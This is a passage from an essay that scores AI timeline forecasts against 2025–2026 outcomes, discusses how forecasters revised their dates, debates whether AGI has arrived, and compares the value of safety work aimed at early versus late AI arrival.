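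According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts in 2025 how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of them said 81% and another quarter said 30%. AI solved one in September 2026. Judged only on whether AI would solve one by 2040, this result favours the optimists by just 2.7 to 1, the ratio of 81% to 30%. The early date should favour them more, but the answers for 2040 don't show how much probability each group gave to a solution in 2026.

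### Checking inputs and milestones

When a forecast combines several estimates, some of them can prove wrong long before the forecast date. For example, effective compute grew much faster than Cotra and Davidson assumed in their forecasts.

Forecasts can also be checked against milestones on the way to superintelligence. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts, including his own, against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that reading their "six months" as 6 to 18 months would have worked well.

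| Milestone | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium problem | AI researchers, December 2024: median around 2054 | September 2026 |
| The same, by December 2027 | Todd: 7% | September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
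| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: none yet | None yet |

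Todd attributes much of his error to one mistake. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he guessed that it would end up about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. If other forecasters made the same guess, their misses share one cause and should not count as half a dozen independent failures. Todd had also treated a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% as small, though on the curve that progress was following, it was as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

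The last row deserves more weight than it usually gets, because GDP and employment are closer to what "transformative" means than a programming test is, and most forecasters were right about them. The record of the past 18 months is good evidence that AI improves quickly at tasks with checkable answers, but weaker evidence of how soon that improvement will change the economy. The period also began just as progress was accelerating, so almost any cautious forecaster would have underestimated it.

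Scenarios can be scored too. In August, the AI Futures Project judged that AI was advancing about 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. It also found clear misses. The scenario had China merging its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which had not happened, and a survey showed no increase in how much the public thinks about AI. In November, the scenario looked too slow on a different measure. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up its own development by an amount the scenario did not reach until five months later.

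This kind of scoring requires forecasters to commit themselves in advance. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for naming a date, but says it would have been better if the company had defined its target more precisely and predicted what would happen before that date. It also describes what would have to happen in the period up to 2027 for the prediction to be on course, so that people can judge it before the deadline.

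### Which way the revisions went

Someone who gives an event a 20% chance today and expects to say 30% next month should say 30% now. A good forecaster's probabilities will change, but nobody should be able to predict the direction, so a long series of changes in the same direction suggests that the forecaster reacts too slowly to evidence.

The size of the changes is also limited. If a probability starts at p and settles at 0 or 1, the squares of all its changes should add up to p(1 − p) on average. For an event that starts at 50%, the total is 0.25, equal to about eleven changes of 15 percentage points. Someone whose forecast moves that much every month for years is overreacting to the news.

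On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over a five-year period, according to a graph Ord reproduces. Since five years had passed, the expected date moved about 40 years earlier. A forecaster who knew only that AGI had not arrived would have lengthened the expected wait instead. Nearly all of the fall must therefore come from watching what AI could do, and its size suggests that the community had been too slow to expect rapid progress. The new figure could still be an overreaction to the latest trend.

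The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions. Kokotajlo's dates moved later during 2025, but in the first quarter of 2026 he and his colleagues moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Other people's forecasts followed a similar path. In January, Wiblin published an explanation of why experts' dates were getting later. He called it perhaps the worst-timed thing he had ever published, and by July he had moved his own date about a year earlier.

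Lifland's experience shows why it is risky to judge one forecast by another. An earlier AI Futures Project model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, and he set his own median at 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model. In the group's August update, he thought the later date looked more accurate. By November he expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers, a more demanding milestone, in 2027. If that forecast is right, even the model's date was too late.

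In March 2026 Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on AI governance for the US government, said that AI progress was at around the 90th percentile of what he had expected in 2019 and 2021, as quoted by Wiblin. This means AI had advanced faster than in about 90% of his scenarios. A good forecaster should see progress at least that far above their expectations about one time in ten, so this is a much smaller surprise than the researchers' 2054 date for mathematics.

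### Whether AGI has already arrived

How Davidson's forecast has fared depends on how AGI is defined. If the systems of early 2026 were AGI, as the article in *Nature* argued, then something he gave an 8% chance of happening by 2036 had already happened ten years before that date. Otherwise, the years since his forecast count as further failures to develop AGI and slightly lower the estimated probability.

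Davidson's own definition favours the second reading, since the café in Stockholm shows that the AI of mid-2026 did not meet it. Other people's statements are harder to test. In July 2026 Altman said "We are, like, in the singularity now", another remark quoted by 80,000 Hours, and no measurement could show whether that is true.

Ord accepts that it is debatable whether AGI has arrived, but he still sees some use for the term. He argues that, like a cloud, it is clear from a distance, though it becomes less useful up close. He therefore forecasts when AI will change civilisation, because most plans need to have produced results by then. His markers for this change could come years apart. For example, AI might double the pace of technological progress while most people still have jobs.

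The difficulty remains even with a more exact target. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil all forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. This is easier to check, but the date depends on the hardest jobs just inside the 99%, some of which people may keep for legal or personal reasons. The AI Futures Project's approach seems better. It gives separate dates for a series of milestones, from automated coding to superintelligence, so the rest of the forecast is still usable if one milestone is disputed.

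For superintelligence, which sets a much higher bar, "no success yet" is still a safe premise.

### Planning for early and late dates

Ord describes two mistakes that policymakers make with a wide range of dates. Some choose whichever date suits them, on the grounds that experts consider it credible. He compares them to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Others wait for the uncertainty to clear, which will probably happen too late for them to do much.

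Ord wants governments and universities to prepare more for early dates, when the world will be least ready. But he suspects that people who already work on AI's risks neglect late ones. By 2035 other companies or countries may lead in AI, public opinion may have changed completely, and advice tailored to today's politics may be worthless. A late arrival would also give slow projects, such as founding a research field, time to produce results. Ord once thought it was too late to write another book, since a book takes about five years to have an effect. On his distribution there is a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value.

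That calculation depends on whose distribution one uses. Kokotajlo's median in early 2026 was 2030, so on his view the same book would lose more than half its value. He has since moved his dates earlier.

Cotton-Barratt had argued for extra weight on early scenarios eleven years before. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compares safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with work aimed at the following 50 ("later"). Nobody knows how hard it is to make AI safe either, so he assumes that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total work done. An extra unit of work is then worth 1/r, where r is all the work the problem will ever receive. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on the problem, so each unit counts for more:

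value of soon work / value of later work = (p_soon / p_later) × (n_soon / n_later) × (r_later / r_soon)

Here p is the probability of the scenario, and n measures how relevant today's work will be. He collected estimates from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3, so work on the less likely scenario came out about three times as valuable.

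Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that work attracts more work, so that a 1% increase today remains a 1% increase permanently. In that case, only the work done so far matters. His colleagues' median guess was that the later problem had received three times as much work, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 and favours later work by about half. He expected the truth to lie between the two models. The estimates are shaky under either. Multiplying the lowest guesses for the first model gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives about 150.

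His "soon" period ends in 2035, and 80,000 Hours now thinks AGI will more likely than not arrive by then. If soon and later were equally likely and nothing else had changed, the first model would give 15 and the second 3, so both would favour early scenarios. But much else has changed, including the number of people working on the problem.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions whether early scenarios offer so much opportunity to do good. It compares how much good a person could do if AI research were fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045, setting aside how likely each date is. Early scenarios are more neglected and probably more dangerous, so there is more risk to reduce. But later ones allow money, staff and knowledge to accumulate. If resources grow by 10–25% a year, as they have in the effective altruism community, they would multiply by between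 two and six in the eight years from 2027 to 2035.

The note also gives separate estimates from its two authors, which put a future without an AI takeover at 30–50% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a very fast transition could leave power in a few hands. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in 2035 would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027. The note suggests that experienced researchers who can start now may well achieve that larger cut and should focus on early dates. Funders may do better to aim nearer 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. For work on improving the future in ways other than preventing takeover, the note tentatively favours 2045.

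Forethought puts little trust in these numbers. The authors say they could easily have reached the opposite ranking with a slightly different model, or on a different day. Their absolute estimates of the future's value in the 2027 scenario differ about fivefold, although their ratios are similar. A funder also has to consider how likely each scenario is. If they believe money does 1.5 times as much good in the 2035 scenario but think the 2027 scenario is twice as likely, they should still put the next dollar towards 2027.
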